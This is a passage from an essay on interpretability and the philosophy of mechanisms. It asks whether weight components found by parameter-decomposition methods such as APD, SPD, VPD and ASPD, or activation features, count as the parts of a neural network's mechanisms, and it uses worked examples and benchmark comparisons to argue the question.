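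A second argument for this uses the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* contends that a single direction in the space of all the weights stores this fact, even if the weights involved are scattered over several layers. Changing the weights along this direction would change the network's answer to a question about the sky, but deleting the whole direction should make no difference when the network translates a recipe. This piece of the weights exists in both cases but contributes only in the first. It can therefore explain how the network would answer a question about the sky even while the network is translating a recipe, which no activation present at that moment can do.

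A third argument is that any combination of weight components adds up to weights the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder adds nonlinear units that the network lacks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers therefore don't have to guess in advance what form the computation takes. They can still divide the weights in the wrong places.

### Parts that go by the name of mechanisms

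Papers on parameter decomposition usually call weight components "mechanisms", which can be confusing. A mechanist would call a single component a part, because it is more like one sodium channel than like the whole mechanism of depolarization. The mechanism behind a network's answer would be many components working in a certain order, together with the nonlinearities between them.

The papers also describe components in ways that fit activities better than entities. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests thinking of them as "steps in the neural network's algorithm". But a step is something that happens, while a component is a matrix, which exists even when the network isn't running. The two descriptions are compatible if the matrix is the entity and the step is what it does when it reads from incoming activations and writes to outgoing ones.

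None of this affects the methods, because they don't depend on the word. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have no strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, and add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, or APD, appeared in January 2025 as the first of three closely related methods. It searches for components that meet three requirements:

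- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

Without the first requirement, the components might have nothing to do with the network. Without the second, researchers could divide the weights any way they liked, for example neuron by neuron. Without the third, they could treat the whole network as one component.

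A small network shows what a good answer looks like. It receives five numbers, one for each feature, and has to reproduce them after squeezing them into a layer with only two dimensions. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W with two rows and five columns, multiplies the result by the same matrix turned on its side, adds a constant and applies a ReLU:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

If the inputs rarely contain more than one feature, training tends to arrange the five columns of W like the corners of a regular pentagon. In an idealized version, the columns have length 1:

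- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (0.31, 0.95)
- w₃ = (−0.81, 0.59)
- w₄ = (−0.81, −0.59)
- w₅ = (0.31, −0.95)

Let the constant b be −0.31 for every output. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the two-dimensional layer contains w₂. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures this point along all five directions, which gives 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Adding b and applying the ReLU leaves only the second output nonzero, at 0.69. The network has recovered the right feature, but too weakly. Slightly longer columns in W would correct this.

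Suppose every column of W except the second is set to zero. The layer's activation is still w₂, the five measurements become 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the output is the same as before. If only the second column is set to zero instead, the activation is (0, 0) and every output is zero. On this input, the output therefore depends only on the second column. The same holds for each of the other features and its column, so the natural components of W are its five columns. Each is a rank-one matrix that reads one feature and writes one corner of the pentagon.

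Standard ways of factoring a matrix could not find these components, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces. APD can find all five. It treats all the network's weights as one long list, θ, and each component P_c as another list of the same length. For each input x, it works as follows:

1. It runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
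2. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates to get a reduced set of weights, κ(x), and runs the network again with only these.
3. It adjusts the components to make three losses small.

L_faithfulness = MSE(θ, Σ P_c)

L_minimality = D(f(x|θ), f(x|κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ

The first loss is the mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components. The second measures how far the reduced network's output is from the original network's. The third adds up the singular values of the active components, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. A matrix has as many nonzero singular values as its rank, so this loss favors components of low rank.

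On the network with five features, APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. But the components were about 11% shorter than the columns, and the method needed a special adjustment to work on such a small network.

These components write along the five overlapping feature directions, although the method does not involve searching for features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* therefore proposes defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for exactly that combination. This reverses the order of the previous view, because it defines features in terms of the weight components they activate.

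### From chosen components to random deletions

APD is impractical for anything but toy networks. Each component is as large as the network, researchers have to guess k in advance, and gradients often poorly predict what would happen if a component were removed. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one components. These take up far less memory and are simple by construction. SPD also doesn't require k, and it uses actual ablations instead of gradients.

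SPD trains a small additional network for each component to predict its causal importance, g, from the component's reading. The method then multiplies the component by a number

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays intact. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full, and one with an importance of 0.95 can lose at most 5%. The network has to produce nearly the same output with these altered components as it did originally. The full loss is:

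L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layerwise + β₃ Σ gᵖ

L_random is the change in the output when the method alters the components in every layer. L_layerwise is the change when the method alters one layer at a time, which gives a steadier signal. The last term penalizes importance, since otherwise the method could mark every component as fully needed and never delete anything. The constants β balance the terms.

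Deleting every seemingly unneeded component completely, as APD does, can miss components that affect the output. Two components might cancel each other, with one adding 5 to an output and the other subtracting 5. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output by 5, so both are doing something. Shrinking each component by a random amount reveals this, because the two rarely shrink equally.

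They also rule out a kind of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text that produces the right output for that text on its own, then add one large leftover component so that they all sum to the network's weights. This decomposition would need only one component per text, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails when the supposedly unneeded components are switched partly back on, because they interfere with the output.

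On the network with five features, SPD could use up to 20 components and used five. These five matched the columns of W in direction and were within 1% of them in length. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. SPD found the same five components for W and two more for the identity matrix. The network needs those two on almost every input.

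A two-by-two identity matrix can be split into two rank-one components along any pair of perpendicular directions, and nothing in the network favors one pair over another. Since the two components are always needed together, the whole matrix is a better candidate for a part than either component. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that rank-one components may have to be grouped, which is why they call them "subcomponents".

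A larger toy network shows that the choice of method can affect the answer. It has 50 neurons but approximates 100 functions, one for each input feature. APD and SPD both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per function. For the weights leading out of them, APD also found about 100 components, whereas SPD found 50 that were all needed together and so formed a single large one. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen k. They say they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect for the outgoing weights, although toy networks are meant to be cases where researchers know the parts in advance.

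### Deletions chosen to do damage

The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, appeared in May 2026. Random deletions can miss a rare combination that would ruin the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the worst case. At each training step, the method adjusts how much it shrinks each unneeded component to change the output as much as possible, then trains the components so that even this shrinking changes the output little.

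VPD also has a new requirement for simplicity, because being rank-one turned out not to be enough. A single rank-one matrix can carry out two unrelated computations, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative, and some decompositions contained components like this. The new loss penalizes components that the network needs often:

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + G)

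The sum runs over all components and all N positions in a batch of text, and G is the component's total of gᵖ over the batch. Suppose a component has an importance of 1 at eight positions, four for each of two unrelated jobs. It adds 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, to the loss before the division by N. Splitting it into two components with one job each lowers this to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. The penalty on importance alone would be 8 in both cases, so it wouldn't favor the split.

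The complete loss has five terms:

L_VPD = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_leftover

The last term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. The method always treats any remaining difference as unneeded, so removing it should also leave the output nearly unchanged.

A component can be active in two senses, one measured by its component activation and the other by its causal importance. One component that Bushnaq and colleagues examined responds mainly to verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation is only 2.9 and its importance is 0.

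For a mechanist, a component's activation describes its activity, and its causal importance describes whether that activity contributes to the phenomenon. Both matter because an entity can be active without affecting the outcome, in which case it isn't part of the mechanism. A heart makes a sound when it beats, but the sound doesn't help to pump blood. Similarly, the component is active on the second "like", but it isn't part of the mechanism that predicts the next word there.

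### The components of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer language model. They decomposed 24 matrices, six in each layer, and left out the matrices that translate between text and activations. The method could use up to 38,912 components and used 9,972, with 3,709 in the first layer and 848 in the second. At each position in a text, the model needs an average of 205 of the 9,972 components, or about 2%.

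The number of components seems to depend more on the model than on how many the method has room for. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as much room, and each time the method used about 6,500 to 7,000 components, by a slightly stricter count. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to find more features when they are allowed more. In VPD, adding narrower components doesn't help if they interfere with the output whenever they are partly switched on. One would expect a stable count if the parts were there to be found, though it doesn't show that these are the right ones.

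The components can be combined to explain how the model produces an answer. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues narrowed the components that matter for this prediction to 150 and traced the strongest connections between them. On one path, components in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention components in the last layer carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Deleting the last component on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". On the other path, components respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. Together, these components are much closer to what a mechanist means by a mechanism than any single component is. They are entities whose activities follow one another in a definite order and at definite positions in the text.

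The account is incomplete because Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 components. The decomposition is also imperfect. The model predicts text noticeably worse when it runs on only the components marked as needed. A long enough search also still finds combinations of supposedly unneeded components that ruin the output when removed.

Another weakness is that two runs of VPD on the same model don't find the same components. When researchers matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.51 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions. Random directions in a space with 768 dimensions would usually score far lower, so the runs partly agree. But if failure to recur counts against transcoder features, it also counts against weight components. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because components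 that are always needed together can be divided in many ways, as with the identity matrix. In that case the groups would be the parts, and it would matter whether the groups recur. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping components, and one of its groups responds to opening angle brackets and spans two layers. But they didn't tune the method carefully and rarely used it.

### Changing what a component writes

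If a component is an entity with its own reading and writing directions, researchers should be able to change one of them and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, so a colon before a list doesn't activate them. They took one of these components and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face:

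W′ = W − (u + αo)vᵀ

Here v is the component's reading direction, u is its old writing direction, o is a direction of length 1 that promotes the letter, and α is the strength of the edit. The subtraction is needed because this component's readings on emoticons are negative, and the two minus signs cancel.

The edit worked, with fairly small effects on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights, to make the same change. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, they did better on both. The researchers call their example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components that handled only emoticons.

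The edit is good evidence that the component reads what the researchers think it reads. It is weaker evidence about what the component normally writes, because the edit discarded the original writing direction. A researcher with a reliable emoticon feature could have had much the same success by adding the direction for "o" to the activations whenever the feature was active. Editing the weight component makes the change to the network permanent, so nobody has to monitor its activations.

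The method may also not extend easily to larger models. Cao and colleagues report that VPD's components are not interpretable in those models and that editing them gives poor results.

### Decomposing only what one task needs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) avoids some of the difficulty by decomposing only the weights that a model needs for chosen inputs. The method trains on two streams of text. On the target text, the model has to work with a few rank-one components while an adversary shrinks everything else. On all other text, a large catch-all component containing the rest of the weights stays fully switched on. Without this second stream, the components would fit the target text but could behave arbitrarily on other text, because a narrow set of inputs leaves most directions in activation space unused.

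They first took the same four-layer model and targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 components, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition required. A model with only these components made predictions close to the original's on CSS, but its predictions on every other language collapsed. On English text, it mostly predicted "the". Some components had very specific roles. For example, the model needs one component for indentation in CSS but not in Python.

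Their clearest test used a 12-layer model that had memorized the endings of two lines Python programmers nearly always write the same way, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 components, some needed for only one of the lines and some for both. When Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the components specific to one line, the model no longer produced that line's ending, but its output on the other line and on nearly all other text stayed the same.

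They then swapped the writing directions of a component specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", leaving the reading directions unchanged. As they had predicted, the model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It still predicted "np" normally in unrelated contexts. This swap is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit because it depends on both what the two components read and what they write, and because the method was not trained to allow such swaps. However, they tried it on only two pairs of components, and short memorized phrases are an easy case.

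Targeted decompositions also agree better with one another. Two runs on the "numpy" and "pandas" lines in the four-layer model produced closely matching components, especially in their reading directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for both lines at once, 69 of the 77 components had a strong match in the single-line decompositions.

However, they note that because these components handle only the range of activations that the target text produces, they are not identical to those of a full decomposition. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the parts are in the weights regardless of the input, because choosing a different set of texts changes the components but not the weights. A defender can reply that the right texts are the ones the network was trained on, since those shaped its weights, and that a narrower choice gives only a partial view of the same components.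 This is plausible, but the division into parts then depends on the inputs as well as the weights, as it did for the small two-by-two layer.

### Single weights in sparse networks

Researchers could avoid the problem of how to divide the weights if each weight had a clear function. A single weight is the simplest component, since it takes one number as input and contributes to one other. Finding a clear function for each weight seems hopeless in ordinary networks, because each one is involved in many unrelated tasks. But in 2025, Gao and colleagues trained a transformer on Python code with about 99% of its weights forced to zero, and the remaining weights formed small, readable circuits.

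Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the remaining weights one at a time. For each weight, their procedure was:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these positions to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules, as short Python functions, for when the weight matters.
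3. Test each rule by deleting the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. A good rule should restore most of the model's lost performance.
4. Delete the weight only where the rule applies. Now most of the performance should stay lost.

The fourth step and a limit on how often a rule may apply, at most half of all positions, both exclude vague rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then checked the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text. By their strictest test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the Python model had a reliable rule, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Their abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%.

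Weights can reveal more than activations. Judging by its activations, one neuron in the Python model detects numbers. That description is correct, but it leaves out the different roles of the neuron's nine nonzero incoming weights. The procedure found different rules for these weights, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits.

The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most mention only one or two neighboring words. Some weights may have clear roles that such rules can't express. A greater limitation is that sparse training changes the network, so the results show that a transformer can have individual weights as parts, but not that ordinary transformers do. The figures for the dense models suggest that individual weights aren't parts in ordinary networks, so any parts in their weights must each be spread over many weights.

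### Can weights that do everything have separate parts?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a network's weights have no functionally discrete parts. They were concerned with beliefs. When people explain an action, they assume that one belief can lead to it while another belief that would also have been a good reason for it plays no role. Ramsey and colleagues thought that many neural networks contain nothing that could play the role of such separate beliefs.

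Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network with four hidden units to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more. Many weights differed between the two networks, and no identifiable group of weights stored the additional statement. They concluded that such a network stores its information holistically. Since many weights contribute to every answer and each weight helps to store many statements, they thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had produced a given answer.

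Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied that representations can share weights without acting together. As a counterexample, they described a network that stores several representations in the same units and connections, but where not all the representations are causally active at the same time.

Weight components make it easy to see how this is possible. Take a layer whose matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (2, −2). It is the sum of two components:

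- Component E reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 0). As a matrix it has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- Component F reads (1, −1) and writes (1, 2). As a matrix it has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2).

On the input (1, 1), E has a reading of 2 and F a reading of 0, so E alone produces the output (2, 0). On (1, −1), F alone produces (2, 4). The 2 in the upper left corner is the sum of a 1 from E and a 1 from F, so setting it to zero would change both outputs. Anyone who examined the weights one at a time would conclude that this weight is involved in both outputs, but deleting E changes only the first output, and deleting F changes only the second.

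So the premise that each weight takes part in many tasks can be true while the conclusion is false. A trained network might still have no such components. If every way of splitting the weights left most components necessary on most inputs, Ramsey and colleagues would be right about that network. VPD's result is evidence against this for one small language model, which needs about 2% of its components at each position. The evidence is weaker because the method was designed to find sparse use. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they train the components accordingly. Still, that training could have failed, and the ablations test whether it did. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unneeded components still ruins the output, so the model's components are separate only to a degree.

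The experiment with "numpy" and "pandas" comes closest to the original dispute. The two endings are like two of the stored statements, and Vigouroux and Sharkey could delete either without deleting the other, so it does make sense to ask which memory produced a given completion. But the two memories are not completely separate, because 32 of the 77 components in the four-layer model appear to serve both lines.

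Even a clean set of components would not give Ramsey and colleagues the separate beliefs they were looking for. A belief that princesses are female would have to be a single state that can act as a unit, whereas the prediction of "her" involves 150 components. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the sentence to "The prince lost", for which the model predicts "his", 95 of the 150 reappeared at the same positions, but the path that had carried the information that the princess is female did not.

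## The view that both are parts: weights that read and write features

Counting both weights and features as parts would cover what a list of either one leaves out. For example, when a small language model completes "The princess lost" with "her", a list of the weight components involved leaves out the pattern of activations that passes between them. A list of the features includes "princess" and "female" but leaves out the weights that turn one into the other.

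Cao and colleagues defend a version of this view, giving an example from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Features for news organizations such as NBC and Fox connect strongly to a component in the MLP's first matrix that responds to those names. That component connects to one in the second matrix that responds to news in general and writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. We need the features to explain why the components respond when they do, and the components to explain why particular broadcasters lead to the general topic of news.

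An explanation can mention something that isn't part of the mechanism, as an explanation of a lock mentions its key. But the key comes from outside the lock, while these features are inside the network, on the causal path from its input to its output.

### Read effects and write effects

Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), splits activations into features while splitting a weight matrix into rank-one components. Each component has a gate, which serves the same purpose as causal importance in VPD. The gate is 1 at positions in the text where the component is switched on and 0 elsewhere.

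Two quantities relate a component c to a feature i. If the feature comes after the matrix, the write effect is how much the feature's activation, a, changes when the component is switched off:

write effect = aᵢ − aᵢ(without component c)

If the feature comes before the matrix, the read effect is how much the component's gate, g, changes when the feature is removed:

read effect = g_c − g_c(without feature i)

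In the small two-by-two layer, component A reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), and component B reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). On the input (1, 1), the output is (2, 4). Without A it would be (0, 3), so A has a write effect of 2 on the first output feature and 1 on the second. Without B it would be (2, 1), so B's write effects are 0 and 3. Removing the input feature along (1, 0) changes the input to (0, 1). A's gate then falls from 1 to 0 while B's stays at 1, so for this feature A has a read effect of 1 and B has a read effect of 0.

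Cao and colleagues want to split a matrix so that each component has large effects on only a few features. Measuring every effect would take far too long. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, they use 24,576 features and the same number of components, so they would have to test about 604 million pairs at every training step.

### One code for features and components

ASPD uses a shortcut. Like a sparse autoencoder, it encodes the model's activations at each position as a long list of feature activations, of which about 32 are not zero. But each number also sets the gate of the component with the same place in the list. The gate is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some scaling, training minimizes this loss:

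L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

Here y is the real output of the weight matrix, ŷ is the combined output of the components that are switched on, r denotes the activations that the encoder reads, and r̂ is their reconstruction. The first term trains the components, and the second makes sure the list also works as a list of features.

The first term compares outputs at the matrix itself, whereas VPD measures how deletions affect the model's final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues think this local comparison is why ASPD works in larger models. When they added a similar term to VPD, its components became slightly easier to interpret but mostly did no better on other tests.

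Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the weight matrix, only to produce the right outputs on activations that actually occur. Suppose the small layer only ever receives inputs whose two numbers are equal, such as (1, 1). A single component that reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 4) would then give the right output every time, but it wouldn't account for the whole matrix, because subtracting it leaves a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (−3, 3). An ASPD component may therefore summarize what the weights do on typical text without being a piece of them, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find parts.

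### Tests on three models

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight matrix from each of three models: an MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and an attention matrix in the middle of Qwen-3-8B. Because the matrices are of different types, the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the matrix. The other methods were VPD and a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their own framework.

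They ran three main tests:

- **Intruder test.** A language model sees four texts in which a component is switched on and one that belongs to another component, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would give a score of 0.2.
- **Matching test.** Researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and find the feature that each component affects most. A language model compares texts for the component with texts for the feature and gives 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if it is unsure and 1 for different meanings. The final score subtracts the average for random pairs, so chance is 0.
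- **Editing test.** Researchers choose a feature of the separate autoencoder, subtract the components that affect it most from the weights, and measure how much of the resulting change falls on that feature. They compare this share with the share for randomly chosen components, so chance is 1.

| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
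| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Matching | ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| | Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| | VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Editing | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does poorly on the two larger models. When Cao and colleagues counted only positions where a component's causal importance was above 0.1, VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 small rose to 0.53, but its scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed close to chance.

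The editing results look weaker in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the change in Qwen, and about 1% in Gemma, fell on the chosen feature. For one feature among tens of thousands, 5% is a lot, and some of the remaining change may have affected features with nearly the same meaning. But Cao and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the effects as concentrated on the intended features. When they edited up to 50 features at once, Qwen's score rose to 11.1 times chance, though still only 4.4% of the change fell on the chosen features.

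### How much of the match is built in?

ASPD pairs every component with one feature before training starts, so it can't detect when one component serves several features or when several components in the same matrix read the same feature. A feature that the matrix doesn't use still gets a component, which Cao and colleagues assume will end up very small.

The pairing also makes the intruder scores hard to interpret. A component is switched on exactly when its feature is active, so the test uses the same texts that activate the feature. A high score shows that the features are easy to interpret, as the features of many sparse autoencoders already are, but shows very little about the weights.

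The matching test is better evidence, because ASPD does not use the separate autoencoder. The shared code determines when a component is on but not what it writes. A component that is on in texts about cold weather could mainly affect an output feature for legal language, and the judge would give it a low score. The scores are above chance in all three models, so the components tend to write something related to the texts that switch them on.

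How surprising this is depends on the matrix. In Qwen, the encoder reads the activations after the attention layer has added its output to them, so the shared code already contains information about what the matrix wrote. In GPT-2 small, the matrix acts almost directly on the activations that the encoder reads, so much of their content should reappear in its output. Gemma is the hardest case, because a nonlinearity lies between those activations and the matrix. Its score is 0.30; a perfect score would be close to 2.

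VPD's components have no built-in link to features, and their low matching scores show that not every decomposition produces a match. But VPD is a poor control on the larger models, because a judge can't match components that have no clear meaning. The transcoder is more informative because it isn't trained to reconstruct the activations it reads, yet it matches the separate autoencoder about as well as ASPD does. The match therefore doesn't seem to come from forcing the components to share a code with a description of the activations. Reproducing the matrix's output with a few components at a time may be enough to produce it.

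So the method imposes the number of components and their one-to-one pairing with features, but the relation between what activates a component and what it writes is at least partly discovered. It is still unclear whether the components are pieces of the weights. When Cao and colleagues also required the transcoder's components to sum to the matrix during training, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36. If the components were already real pieces of the matrix, the requirement should have lowered the score only slightly.

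### From single components to a circuit

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components in each. To find out which of the 442,368 components work together, they used an interaction score:

interaction = mean(g₂ × e₁) × (u₁ · v₂)

Here e₁ is the earlier component's reading, set to zero wherever its gate is 0, and u₁ is its writing direction. The later component has gate g₂ and reading direction v₂. Suppose u₁ is (2, 1) and v₂ is (1, 0), so their dot product is 2. At four positions, e₁ is 1, 1, 0 and 3, and the later component is on only at the first and last. The mean of e₁g₂ is then (1 + 3)/4 = 1, and multiplying it by the dot product gives an interaction score of 2. As in attribution graphs, a strong connection between two components matters little if they are rarely active together.

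They tested this on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had worked out which attention heads are responsible. A head is a unit of an attention layer with its own weights for choosing which earlier positions to attend to and what to carry over from them. Cao and colleagues looked for the components inside these heads and found roughly the following steps:

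1. In layer 3, a head attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal for a repeated name.
2. In layer 4, a head writes at "went" that this word follows a name.
3. In layer 5, a head at the second "John" uses this signal to attend to "went", and writes a further sign that the name has occurred before.
4. In layer 8, components that respond more strongly to repeated names read the signals from layers 3 and 5. The head attends from "to" to the second "John" and writes information that suppresses certain names.
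5. In layer 9, a head uses this information to attend to "Mary", and promotes female names.

Deleting one pair of components in the layer 8 head, one for prepositions and one for names, removed most of the head's attention to the second "John". Cao and colleagues also tested some components on other text. In sequences of random tokens followed by the same tokens in a different order, the layer 3 component distinguished repeats from first occurrences better than any other.

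This is more detailed than a map of heads, and it shows what passes between them. But Cao and colleagues knew in advance where to look, and they studied a single sentence. They measured how deletions changed the heads' attention, not whether the model still answered "Mary". Their evidence for the links between heads is mostly calculated scores. They also found no component specific to "Mary", so their account, which is based on female and male names, can't explain how the model would choose between Mary and Jane.

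Some of the apparent agreement inside a head is also built in. In each layer, the matrices that determine where a head attends and what information it carries share one code, so components with the same number respond to the same words.

### What a feature's weights reveal

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder's own weights to describe its features, without collecting any example texts. It treats a feature as a pair of directions, the encoder's for reading and the decoder's for writing. These directions can differ considerably. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

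Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens the feature promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few of them dominate. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models are semantic. The share rises from about 10% to 50% as they loosen the thresholds.

They checked the predictions by removing features while the model ran. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position changed that score by about 0.1 or less.

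Many features also influence where the next layer's attention heads attend. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the weights of these heads to find features that should focus a head's attention on a few other features. When they removed such a feature, attention in that head typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a comparable feature. A list of the texts that activate a feature wouldn't reveal this influence.

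The results support the view that both are parts, because the same direction can promote a word, redirect attention or do neither, depending on the weights that read it. They don't show that a feature has a reading side in the model itself, since the encoder belongs to the autoencoder. Liu and Deng acknowledge that removing a feature tests only what it writes.

### Two kinds of entity, or one kind and its states?

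Even if an explanation needs both features and weight components, features may be states of the network rather than a second kind of entity, as voltage is a state of a nerve cell.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about activities. Machamer and colleagues treat activities as a separate category from entities, and Machamer (2002), in *Activities and Causation*, argues that activities are enough to handle the problems of causation. In his early work, Glennan posits only entities and their properties, with one change in a property causing another. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, calls the first position dualism and the second monism.

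Dualists object that monists don't explain how one change brings about another. They argue that saying a channel opened and calcium ions then moved does not explain how the first led to the second, whereas saying that the cell released the ions does. Tabery (2003), in *Synthesizing Activities and Interactions in the Concept of a Mechanism*, concludes that the two accounts complement each other. Kaiser notes the reply that it is up to laboratory scientists to find out how one change leads to another. In a neural network, researchers already know how each layer's inputs lead to its outputs, because they can follow every multiplication and addition. A dualist could answer that multiplying and adding are activities too, but it is hard to see what a separate category of activities would explain.

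Psillos and Ioannidis (2019) argue in *Mechanistic Causation* that there is no extra category. When salt dissolves in water, the dissolving consists in the changes in the salt and doesn't produce them. Similarly, when component A receives (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), its writing would just be the way the output depends on the input and on A's two directions.

Piccinini (2017), in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers*, also rejects a separate category for activities, but describes them as what happens when an entity's powers meet suitable partners. This fits weight components well, since A has the power to write (2, 1) and needs the pattern (1, 0) as its partner. Illari and Williamson (2013), in *In Defence of Activities*, argue instead that a capacity is always a capacity to do something, so the doing comes first. They also argue that activities are more economical, since one activity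 can involve several entities while each capacity belongs to only one. On their account, A and the pattern take part in a single activity of reading. Without activities, A needs a capacity to read the pattern, and the pattern needs a capacity to be read by A. Kaiser doubts that their account is more economical, because it reduces the number of capacities by adding a category.

Both sides in the dispute accept entities, so none of this directly settles whether features are entities. Kaiser's criteria are more useful. For Kaiser, entities are material objects that bear properties and are wholly present at any moment they exist, whereas activities extend over time, and states belong with activities and processes. A feature's activation on one input looks like a state, so by these criteria it isn't an entity. Like Bechtel and Abrahamsen, Kaiser allows entities to take part passively, but a pattern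 that a component reads could take part this way only if it were an entity.

Kalewold (2021), in *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, proposes a more permissive standard, on which good parts are those that enable a mechanism's activities. Component A can't write anything without an input to read, and the pattern (1, 0) has no effect on the output without weights to read it. By this standard, weights and activations both have a claim to be parts.

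The features that most plausibly count as entities are those that last longer than a single step. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head in layer 3 writes the signal for a repeated name, and the signal stays in the shared activations, which other layers add to, until a head in layer 8 reads it. The signal resembles a chemical messenger that one cell releases and another takes up. But persistence alone doesn't make it an entity, because states can also last, as when a membrane stays depolarized.

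ASPD's read and write effects would be the same whether features are entities or states. If they are entities, each network has a single correct list of features, which researchers should be able to find. If they are states, many descriptions of the same activations can be correct, and some are more useful because they follow the directions that weight components read. Most of the features that transcoders find don't recur from one training run to the next, so it is safer for now to treat features as states and to count a feature as a part only when there is further evidence that it is one.

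## Can something that does not change be a part of a mechanism?

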